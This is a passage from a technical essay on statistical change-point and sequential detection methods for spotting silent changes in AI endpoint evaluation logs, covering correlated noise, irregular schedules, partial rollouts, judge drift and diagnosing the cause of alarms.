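McGonigle and Cho suggest that the shifts in the average that the other methods reported between 2007 and 2009 were false detections caused by the burst of variance. This is plausible, since those methods use one noise level for the whole series. McGonigle and Cho link the 2020 shift to demand for larger homes during the pandemic.

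But house prices did fall during the crisis, so a temporary dip in the average is also plausible. WCM.gSa's dip lasted 16 months, and the shortest moving sum window, at 20 months, would have diluted it. McGonigle and Cho support their reading with an estimate of the variance over time, but they calculated it after removing only the two shifts WBS2 had found, so a real dip in 2008 could also have raised it. The local noise estimate could not follow a three-year burst closely either. For this short series, they used windows four times the segment length, and with a minimum segment of 40 months, the shortest window covers more than thirteen years.

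Short bursts cause the same difficulty in evaluation logs. Suppose the noise is independent and its standard deviation doubles for 60 of 1,000 hourly runs. With a global average of the variance, a comparison of two 30-run windows inside the burst reaches the threshold of 4.83 at about 2.6 true standard deviations. A local average over 300 runs raises this to 3.1, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

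### Searching for changes in the noise itself

To find out whether the noise has changed, a tester can search for changes in variance and correlation directly. Korkas and Fryzlewicz (2017), in *Multiple change-point detection for nonstationary time series using wild binary segmentation*, do this with squared differences between neighbouring stretches of the data. At the finest scale, the method replaces each score with

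(X_t − X_{t−1})²/2,

whose expected value is g(0) − g(1) if the mean is constant. This rises when the variance rises and falls when neighbouring runs become more strongly correlated. Coarser scales compare averages of 2, 4 or more runs in the same way. Wild binary segmentation then searches the squared differences for shifts in their average, after dividing each CUSUM statistic by the average square in its interval.

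In the earlier example with 100 fresh questions, the expected value at the finest scale rises from 9 to 21 when accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. A 3-point shift in the mean with no change in variance would raise only one of these values, by 4.5 on average. The search is therefore very sensitive to lasting changes in the noise and barely affected by a single shift in the mean.

Its standard thresholds do not work for every kind of noise. Korkas and Fryzlewicz ran the version that combines all scales on 100 unchanged series of 1,024 values for each of several noise models. It gave 1 false alarm for independent noise, 5 for AR(1) noise with a coefficient of 0.9, 48 for AR(1) noise with a coefficient of −0.9, and 88 for a strongly oscillating AR(2) process. The count was high at −0.9 because such noise comes in clusters that look like changes in variance. When they fitted an autoregressive model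 to each series and set the threshold by simulating from that model, the counts fell to 0, 1, 5 and 5. A tester should set the threshold the same way, though the theory assumes normally distributed noise.

If the search detects a change in the noise, the tester can estimate the noise separately before and after that date, provided both periods are long enough.

### Cycles and slow trends

A daily or weekly cycle in server load could make scores rise and fall without any lasting change. Tschisgale and Wulff's evidence for such cycles is weak, as explained earlier, but the tester can protect against them with little effort.

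Suppose an hourly log has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its expected score also swings 3 points above and below its average every day. A 60-hour window covers two and a half days, so of two neighbouring windows, one contains an extra high half-day and the other an extra low one. The squared block differences include this swing, which raises the estimated noise level from 3.0 to 4.2 points. The scan then gives few extra false alarms, but the statistic for every real shift is about 29% smaller.

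With windows of 48 or 72 hours, the daily cycle cancels completely. A tester with hourly runs could therefore use bandwidths that are multiples of 24, or multiples of 168 to cancel a weekly cycle as well. The longest segment with its own noise estimate should then be 48 runs, instead of the usual 78 for a log of 1,000 runs, so that its blocks also cover whole days.

Wild binary segmentation uses intervals of many lengths, so the tester has to remove the daily cycle first, as McGonigle and Cho removed seasonal patterns from their air pollution data. The simplest way is to subtract the average score for each hour of the day. If the daily pattern differs between days of the week, as Tschisgale and Wulff suggest, the tester needs a separate average for each of the week's 168 hours. In a log of 1,000 runs, each average would use only about six scores.

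If the start time of the runs drifts, a daily cycle in the scores can look like a much slower one. Suppose a test takes an hour and each run starts 24 hours after the last one ends. The runs then start 25 hours apart, so each starts an hour later in the day than the one before. The scores in the log form a wave 24 runs long, with about twelve high scores followed by twelve low ones. Starting every run at the same time of day prevents this.

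A slow trend can also look like a step. Suppose the expected score falls steadily by 4 points over 1,000 runs, with the same noise as in logs A and B. The two halves differ by 2 points on average, so a split in the middle gives a scaled statistic of √250 × 2/5.06 ≈ 6.2. This exceeds the threshold, and wild binary segmentation would usually report a change near run 500, although the expected score falls no faster there than elsewhere.

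The moving sum test can help distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline. A sudden 2-point drop after run 500 would give the same whole-log statistic as the steady decline, but with a bandwidth of 150 its expected moving sum statistic would be 3.4, compared with 1.0 for the decline. A large statistic over the whole log and small ones in every moving window therefore suggest a trend. In this example the two expected values differ by only 2.4 standard deviations, so the check is informative but not decisive.

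### Runs at uneven intervals

Both scanning methods count runs, not hours. This matters because serial dependence usually fades with time. The irregular autoregressive model, which Elorrieta, Eyheramendy and Palma (2019), in *Discrete-time autoregressive model for unequally spaced time-series observations*, describe and apply to the brightness of stars, makes the correlation between two values depend on the time between them:

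correlation = φ^h,

where h is the gap in hours, if φ is the correlation after one hour. With φ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.53 after six hours, 0.28 after twelve and 0.08 after a day.

Suppose a tester switches such a test from hourly to daily runs. For 60-run segments, the half-difference variance is 10.5 times the variance of a single run in the hourly part, but only about 1.2 times in the daily part. If each part is half of the log, one estimate for the whole log is about 5.8 times the single-run variance. In the hourly part, the threshold of 4.83 amounts to 3.6 true standard deviations, so false alarms become more likely. In the daily part, every statistic is less than half as large as it should be.

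A change of schedule also changes how much time the bandwidth covers. Thirty daily runs cover a month, while thirty fortnightly runs cover almost fourteen months. A fault that lasts two months affects about 60 daily runs but only four fortnightly ones. The tester should scan parts with different schedules separately, and only lasting changes are likely to show up in the fortnightly part. If nobody recorded when the schedule changed, the tester could search for the date with the method in *Ensemble Binary Segmentation for irregularly spaced data with change-points* (Korkas, 2020). It looks for changes in the waiting times between events and does not analyse the scores.

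Scattered gaps are much less harmful. Datta and Du, in *Nonparametric HAC Estimation for Time Series Data with Missing Observations*, prove that an analyst can ignore the gaps, number the observed values consecutively, and still get a consistent estimate of the long-run variance that applies to their average. That variance is

Σ κ(j) g(j),

where the sum runs over all positive and negative distances j, and κ(j) is the number of observed pairs at distance j divided by the number of observed values. For example, if half of all hourly runs are missing at random, κ(0) is 1 and every other κ(j) is 0.5. With φ = 0.9, the long-run variance falls from 19 to 10 times the variance of a single run, because the remaining runs are further apart. Squared differences between blocks of observed runs should adapt in the same way, as long as the gaps are spread evenly over the log.

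Filling gaps with invented scores is worse. Datta and Du warn that even drawing a straight line across a gap adds serial correlation. Tschisgale and Wulff replaced nine missing time points, about a day's worth, with the average of their series. Those nine hardly matter in a series of 702 time points, but if a log contains a shift, its overall average lies between the old and new levels, so filling gaps with it may blur the change.

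The proof also requires the gaps between runs to be independent of the scores, and extra runs triggered by complaints violate this condition. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and φ = 0.9. Whenever the noise falls more than one standard deviation below zero, users complain and the tester adds ten hourly runs, starting at once. The score is on average 4.6 points too low when users complain, and the ten runs average about 3 points too low, although the endpoint has not changed. Because the ten runs are strongly correlated, they carry only as much information about the average as 1.4 independent runs. The tester should label the extra runs and leave them out of the scan.

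### Three possible repairs

Binning averages all runs within a fixed period, such as a day, into one entry. This restores even spacing, but the noise still varies if some days have more runs than others. In an earlier example, the randomness of the answers contributed a variance of 5 and a slow fluctuation contributed 1. A day with one run has a variance of 6, while a day with ten hourly runs has a variance of about 1.2. Using the same number of scheduled runs every day avoids this. Binning also shortens the log. Ninety days of hourly runs make 2,160 entries but only 90 daily averages, and the segment-length noise estimates need about 250.

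The second repair is a model in continuous time. In the irregular autoregressive model, each noise value is

e_j = φ^h e_{j−1} + σ√(1 − φ^(2h)) ε_j,

where h is now the time since the previous run, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the ε_j are uncorrelated shocks with a variance of 1. Elorrieta and colleagues estimate φ and σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed series most probable. The tester could then subtract the predictable part of each score and divide by the size of the remaining noise, which would put hourly and daily runs on the same scale.

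In this model, testing more often may add little information when all the noise varies slowly. With φ = 0.9, 24 hourly runs contain only about 1.5 times as much information about a lasting shift as one daily run. Frequent runs help much more if most of the noise comes from the randomness of individual answers.

The basic model fits that kind of log badly, though. With the variances of 5 and 1 above, the correlation is 0.15 after one hour and 0.135 after two, whereas a model with φ = 0.15 would predict only 0.02 after two hours. The tester would have to add a separate term for the randomness of the answers. The basic model also allows only positive correlation, which is why Elorrieta and colleagues use complex numbers to extend it to negative correlation. A shift in the mean would also distort the estimate of φ. Nobody has yet tested such a model in combination with either scanning method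 on AI logs.

The third repair is to run the evaluation at a random hour each day. This turns a daily cycle into independent noise, so the cycle can no longer create slow waves. A cycle that swings 3 points on either side of the average adds 4.5 to the variance. If the variance was 9 before, the tester needs 50% more runs for the same precision.

A rotating schedule avoids most of that drawback. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing measurements evenly over one or more whole weeks. A tester who can make only about one run a day could run the test every 27 hours. The runs would then fall at eight evenly spaced times of day over nine days, and in all 56 three-hour slots of the week over nine weeks. Windows whose length is a multiple of eight runs would cancel the daily cycle.

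### Changes that reach only some requests

If a provider sends a fraction w of requests to a changed model that scores δ points lower, the average score falls by wδ. The number of runs needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detection takes 1/w² times as many runs as it would if every request went to the changed model. At 16%, the peak rate of the Sonnet 4 routing fault, that factor is about 39.

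The table gives the number of independent runs needed on each side of the change for the expected difference to equal three standard deviations. In this example, the model scores 5 points lower after the change on the fixed set of 100 questions, and its score has a variance of 5 per run.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Runs on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 4 |
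| 50% | 2.5 points | 15 |
| 16% | 0.8 points | 141 |
| 5% | 0.25 points | 1,440 |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 36,000 |

These figures assume the provider routes each question independently. If routing is sticky, a whole run goes to the same servers, so most runs are normal and a few are entirely affected. Suppose 16% of runs reach a faulty server and score 20 points lower. The average still falls by 3.2 points, but the standard deviation of a single run rises from 2.2 to 7.7 points, so a comparison of averages needs about 56 runs on each side instead of nine. However, about five of every 30 runs would score 20 points too low, which would be obvious from the individual scores. Testing for a change in variance may then detect the fault sooner than testing for a shift in the mean.

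A gradual rollout turns a step into a ramp. If the affected share rises evenly from zero to 100% over R runs, and two windows of G runs each meet in the middle of the ramp, the expected moving sum statistic is 1 − R/(4G) times as large as for a sudden change (for R up to 2G). A three-day rollout in an hourly log reduces the statistic by 30% with G = 60 and by 12% with G = 150. The reported date is most likely to be near the middle of the ramp, after some users have already received the new model. If the provider assigns whole accounts to the old or the new model, a tester with one account sees a sudden step on the date that account switches, which may differ from the date for other accounts.

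A test that always runs at the same hour can miss a change entirely. Chauvin and colleagues mention the possibility that providers switch to lighter models during peak traffic. A test that runs every night at 3 a.m. might never reach such a model, even if it served half of all daytime requests. GardenBench, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run once a day, has the same limitation if it always runs at the same hour. A fixed hour makes successive scores easier to compare, but the results apply only to that hour. Running the test at several times of day, with a separate log for each, would reveal a change that affects only busy periods.

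### When the measuring conditions change

A provider can also break a test by changing which requests it accepts. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring a minimum of 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues had been asking for a single token, so their requests returned errors instead of log probabilities. OpenAI's own API still accepted single-token requests.

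Asking for 16 tokens instead of one would have raised the cost of an hourly check from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year at the prices Chauvin and colleagues use. The first token should have the same log probabilities either way, but the tester cannot assume this. A tester could have checked by sending both kinds of request to OpenAI's own API for a few days and comparing the results. Without that comparison, it is safer to start a new log, because a shift at the point where the setting changed could come from the new setting.

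An error message at least makes the problem visible, unless the scoring program counts it as a wrong answer. In that case, rejected requests look like model failures, and a few hours of errors look like a sharp drop in accuracy. The tester should therefore store errors separately and record the number of valid answers in each run. Even when every request succeeds, test queries that are easy to recognise may not represent ordinary traffic.

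## Repeated checks and the cause of an alarm

The thresholds in the moving sum test and wild binary segmentation are meant for one search of a finished log. A tester watching a live endpoint will want to rerun the search after every new run, and each repeat gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, warn that an analyst who repeats such a test whenever data arrive will eventually report a nonexistent change with probability one.

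How quickly that happens depends on the rule. Suppose a tester applies the moving sum test to 1,000 hourly runs, with a bandwidth of 60 at the 5% level. The limit formula behind the test's threshold implies 0.051 expected false alarms in those runs. If the tester then searches only the latest 1,000 runs each time, the threshold stays the same and false alarms continue at that rate. If the tester searches the whole log, the threshold rises as the log grows, and the expected number of false alarms by run n is only 0.051 × (1 + ln(n/1,000)). The table gives the resulting chance of at least one false alarm.

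| Searches | Latest 1,000 runs only | Whole log |
|---|---|---|
| One, after run 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| After every run up to run 2,000 | 10% | 8% |
| After every run for a further year | 39% | 15% |

These figures assume that the tester knows the noise level exactly, so the real figures would be higher. The threshold for wild binary segmentation rises faster with the length of the log, and if the noise level is known, a false alarm is not certain however many times the method is rerun. But most of its false alarms come from errors in the noise estimate, and each rerun makes a new estimate. McGonigle and Cho's simulations search each log only once, so they don't measure the effect of rerunning the method.

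### Dates that move and vanish

The database company MongoDB reruns a change-point search after every set of performance tests and replaces the old list of change dates with the new one. Daly, Brown and colleagues expect a date to move occasionally, or to disappear, as more results come in (*The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions*, 2020).

The moving sum test would do the same on log B, whose expected score falls by 12 points after run 470. With a bandwidth of 60, the latest date the test can examine is always 60 runs old. By run 489, the later window contains 19 bad runs. That is enough to cross the threshold, so the test reports a change after run 429, which is 41 runs too early. Ignoring noise, the reported date then moves forward by one with each new run until it reaches 470. A tester should therefore treat a date as provisional while it is the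 latest one the test can examine.

A reported change date can also disappear from later checks as the log grows. Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *Hunter* when developers had fixed faults soon after introducing them. Log B shows how a short-lived change can disappear. When the log ends at run 530, a single split of the whole log at the fall gives a scaled statistic of 17.3. After 470 more normal runs, the same split gives 4.2, which is below the threshold. Wild binary segmentation avoids this by searching shorter intervals, but a marginal change can still disappear because the threshold rises from 4.58 at 500 runs to 5.07 at 2,000.

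Fleming and colleagues addressed this by searching overlapping windows of fixed size. According to *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (2025), which describes later work on Hunter under its new name, a new result then cannot affect anything older than the latest window, so the dates of older changes are final. But the search can no longer compare long stretches, which it needs to do to find small, lasting drops.

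### The shortest delay

Suppose the expected score drops by d points after a long stable period, and ℓ runs have followed. Their average has a standard deviation of about s_∞/√ℓ, where s_∞ is the long-run standard deviation, so the scaled statistic is about d√ℓ/s_∞. It reaches a threshold of c when

ℓ = (c × s_∞/d)².

Log A has a 3-point drop and a long-run standard deviation of 5.2. With a threshold of 4.8, detecting the drop takes (4.8 × 5.2/3)² ≈ 70 runs, which is about three days of hourly runs, or ten weeks of daily runs with the same noise. Because of the noise, about half of such drops would take longer to detect.

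A short history makes the delay longer. With 200 runs before the drop, the tester needs about 106 after it to detect it, and with fewer than 69 before it, no number of later runs is enough. Delays of three to five days are common at MongoDB.

### Page's CUSUM chart

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that updates a running total with each new score. To watch for a fall of d points from a normal level μ, the tester calculates

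C_n = max(0, C_{n−1} + μ − d/2 − X_n)

and raises an alarm when C_n exceeds a limit h. With a normal level of 80 and d = 3, every score below 78.5 raises the total. Scores of 79, 77, 76, 78 and 75 give totals of 0, 1.5, 4, 4.5 and 8. A second chart with the signs reversed watches for rises.

Testers usually set h to give a target average run length, the expected number of runs until a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that Page's procedure has the shortest worst-case average delay of all rules with the same average run length, provided the analyst knows the score distributions before and after the change.

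If x = dh/s_∞², a random-walk approximation gives an average run length of

(2s_∞²/d²)(eˣ − x − 1)

before a change and an average delay of (2s_∞²/d²)(e⁻ˣ + x − 1) after one. For log A's noise and d = 3, a limit of 73 points gives an average run length of 20,000, or about a 5% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 runs. The average delay is then about 43 runs, compared with roughly 70 for segmentation. The chart is faster because the tester has told it the old level and the size of the drop to expect.

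Correlated noise is as damaging here as in the scanning methods. A tester who assumed independent runs with the same standard deviation of 3 points would calculate an average run length of 20,000 for a limit of 28, but the true figure would be a few hundred runs at most.

### Betting that the score has fallen

A newer family of tests lets the tester look after every run and stop at any time. The tester bets imaginary money that the score will be below normal. Let x_t be the score of run t as a fraction between 0 and 1, and m its expected value if nothing has changed. The tester starts with a wealth of W_0 = 1 and chooses a stake λ_t before each run, using only earlier scores. After the run, the wealth is

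W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(m − x_t)).

The stake may be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − m), so the wealth can never become negative. If the expected value of x_t, given all earlier scores, is m, then the expected value of W_t is W_{t−1}. No way of choosing stakes makes money on average. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then says that

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

The reasoning is simple for α = 5%. A tester who stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1, so this can happen in at most one log out of 20, however long the log runs. Here are three runs with m = 0.80 and a constant stake of 2:

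| Run | Score | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96 | 1.27 |

The cap on the stake limits how fast the wealth can grow. With m = 0.80 the highest stake is 5, so a lasting 3-point fall multiplies the wealth by about 1.15 per run, and the wealth takes about 22 runs to reach 20. For the fixed set of 100 questions, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the delay formula gives a delay of only 12 or 13 runs for segmentation.

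A long quiet period also reduces wealth. With those questions and a constant stake of 5, wealth typically falls to about 0.04 after 500 uneventful runs, and the tester would have to recover that loss before an alarm. Shin and colleagues restart the bet whenever wealth is below 1, just as Page's chart restarts at zero. Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α then guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, without assuming independent scores. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's because false alarms will eventually occur.

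### What the guarantee assumes

Betting tests work without independence as long as every score has the same expected value given the past. Serial dependence violates this condition. If the noise has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 and one score is 4 points below the mean, the next will be 2 points below it on average. A tester who raises the stake after low scores can therefore profit even if the endpoint never changed.

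Even with a small constant stake, correlated noise raises the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α from α to about α^r, where r is the variance of a single run divided by the long-run variance. For log A's noise, r is 9/27, so the nominal 5% becomes 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 37%. With a correlation of 0.08 between neighbouring runs, which is plausible for a daily log, it becomes about 8%. A test that is valid at every look therefore handles repeated looks, but the tester still has to account for correlated noise.

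A wrong baseline causes a similar problem. Suppose the tester estimates m from 25 runs on the 100 fixed questions. The estimate will typically be off by 2.2/√25 ≈ 0.4 points. If it is half a point too high, the wealth grows by almost 2% per run at a stake of 5 and reaches 20 after about 160 runs, even though the model has not changed. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes an alternative for unknown baselines that builds confidence intervals backwards from the latest data.

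Some sequential methods do allow serial dependence. *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (2019) starts from a stable initial period and compares the averages before and after every possible later split, while controlling the false-alarm rate over an unlimited monitoring period. *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020) recalculates the usual CUSUM statistic after each observation and uses a threshold that accounts for the repeated checks. These methods are probably the closest match to what a tester wants when rerunning a segmentation. According to the 2019 paper, however, its method's false-alarm rate is sensitive to the estimate of the long-run variance.

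Two papers from autumn 2026 construct confidence intervals for an average that remain valid at every look. Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, point out that the main earlier theory excludes standard autoregressive processes, and they extend it using an estimate of the long-run variance. Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, avoid that estimate by scaling the interval with

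V_n² = (1/n²) Σ k²(X̄_k − X̄_n)²,

where X̄_k is the average of the first k scores and k runs from 1 to n. Both guarantees are approximate and need an initial stretch of data before they apply. The intervals are also slow to reveal a recent change, because they describe the average of the whole log. A hundred runs after log A's 3-point drop, that average has moved by only 0.4 points.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) already use sequential evidence on live endpoints in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours, their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests and compares the wording of the replies with a baseline sample. It combines the p-values of these comparisons and takes a new baseline after each alarm. In trials on a local server, it detected a new model family, a version upgrade, different serving software and compressed weights at the next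 check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The test's p-values come from shuffling replies, which assumes that their order does not matter. Every check also uses the same baseline sample, so an unlucky baseline makes all later comparisons look worse. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the same model on the endpoint run by its creator, Moonshot, raised none. DeepInfra may have changed something every few hours, but routing requests among unequal servers could produce the same result, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart.

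### When the judge changes

If an AI judge scores the answers, its provider can silently update the judge too, which can shift the logged scores even when the tested endpoint hasn't changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the endpoint by having the current judge regularly rescore anchor items, which are fixed answers with fixed human ratings. A change in the endpoint cannot affect these items, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings suggests that the judge changed.

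Li runs one betting process on the anchor items and another on the scores of new answers. Li concludes that the judge changed if the anchor process raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other process does. The wait is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the process on those scores may reach its threshold first.

The main experiment used assistant replies with human ratings on five criteria. Each stream had 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and Li repeated every condition 60 times. One item in five came with an anchor, drawn from a set of 200.

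- **Updated judge:** Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more leniently. The verdict was correct in 60 of 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items.
- **Stricter prompt:** Li told the same judge to choose the lower score when torn. With a waiting period of 300 items, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs, with a median delay of 370 items.

A delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 anchor scores. A tester who added 20 anchors to each daily run would wait about five days.

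For comparison, Li tested what the paper calls the industry default, a z-test on a rolling window that the analyst repeats after every observation. It gave a false alarm in 75% of streams without any change. In the streams with a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change had happened. A version of Page's chart with a carefully calibrated limit gave false alarms in only 8% of streams, but it detected the updated judge just 8% of the time. The anchor process gave false alarms in 3%. (Two of its 60 correct verdicts on the updated judge were probably lucky, since Li's comparison of methods credits it with only 97% of detections, apparently leaving out alarms before the change.)

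On a second dataset, of summaries, the anchor process detected the updated judge in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed the stricter prompt in all 120 runs.

The full set-up cost about 0.64 times as much as having the expensive judge score every item, or about 0.7 times with the longer waiting period. A cheaper version cost 0.21 times as much but missed most real declines in the tested system. The process also needs enough anchors, since with 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items it detected the updated judge in only 7% of runs.

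Li's experiments could not test the effect of serial dependence, because they drew anchors at random from a fixed table of cached judge scores, which keeps the expected gap constant. A live judge may be slightly harsher for hours at a time, which would weaken the guarantee as described above. Half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt also contained a real decline in the tested system, which the verdict "judge" does not indicate. The human ratings can also go out of date if people's idea of a good answer changes.

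### Narrowing down the cause

Software companies can investigate an alarm by retesting earlier versions of their code. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the browser maker does this. Mozilla tests the speed of its software every few hours and raises an alarm if a t-statistic exceeds 7 and the speed has changed by more than 2%. It then reruns the test on every version of the code between the last good result and the first bad one. Even so, 12.5% of a year's 3,912 groups of alerts were false, and staff had not resolved another 31%.

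A customer of an AI provider cannot rerun a test on yesterday's model, so any comparison that could explain an alarm has to be set up before the alarm occurs.

Besides anchor items, the most useful comparison is an open model on the tester's own server, with fixed weights and software. The tester runs it on the same questions as the endpoint and scores it with the same program. If scores in both logs drop on the same date, the fault is probably in the test. Subtracting one log from the other helps only if their noise has a correlation above 0.5. With independent noise of equal size, subtraction doubles the variance and therefore the number of runs needed to detect a change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a similar comparison in a betting test, in which the tester gives an old and a new model the same prompts and bets on differences in their scored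 behaviour. This requires access to the old model, which customers of a closed model do not have.

For an open model, the tester can also compare several providers. Leshin and colleagues measure how far each provider's replies are from the pooled replies of all the others, then divide by the median distance. A ratio of 2 means a provider is twice as far from the others as the median provider is. Because of this division, the ratio can miss a change that affects all providers equally.

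If the scores on one endpoint fall, the other series suggest where to look:

| Anchor items | Model on own server | Same model at other providers | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | This provider |
| Shift | Also shifts | Also shifts | The judge |
| Steady | Also falls | Also falls | Questions, settings or scoring program |
| Steady | Steady | Also falls | Something the providers share |

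The case in the last row does occur. Together AI's changelog for 23 January 2026 records that it redirected requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 to the newer DeepSeek-V3.1. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in the same model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and suggest that those providers may have made a similar swap. A steady comparison series rules out only changes large enough to show up in it, so the tester should run it as often as the main test.

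When the comparisons leave the cause of an alarm uncertain, changelogs and direct questions to the provider can settle it. Chauvin and colleagues found that providers often decline to answer, but some will explain a change. After Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that a physical machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers, neither of which a log of scores could have revealed.

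### Dividing the work

Xie (2026) proposes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that an alarm should trigger a response such as an audit, human review or a switch to a fallback. Detecting the change quickly then matters more than dating it exactly, so a sequential method is the right tool. Page's chart is the simplest choice if the tester sets its limit using the long-run variance.

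After an alarm, the tester should collect new runs before running a segmentation. The existing log still contains any unlucky scores that caused the alarm, so segmenting it would not independently confirm a change. With log A's noise, the average of 50 new runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a real 3-point drop would stand out in a single planned comparison with the old level.

Segmentation can then date the change and show whether there was more than one, such as a fault and its repair. It is best to run these searches on a fixed schedule and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them. For a total of 5% over four quarterly searches, each gets 1.25%. With 1,000 runs and a bandwidth of 60, this raises the moving sum threshold from 4.06 to 4.66.
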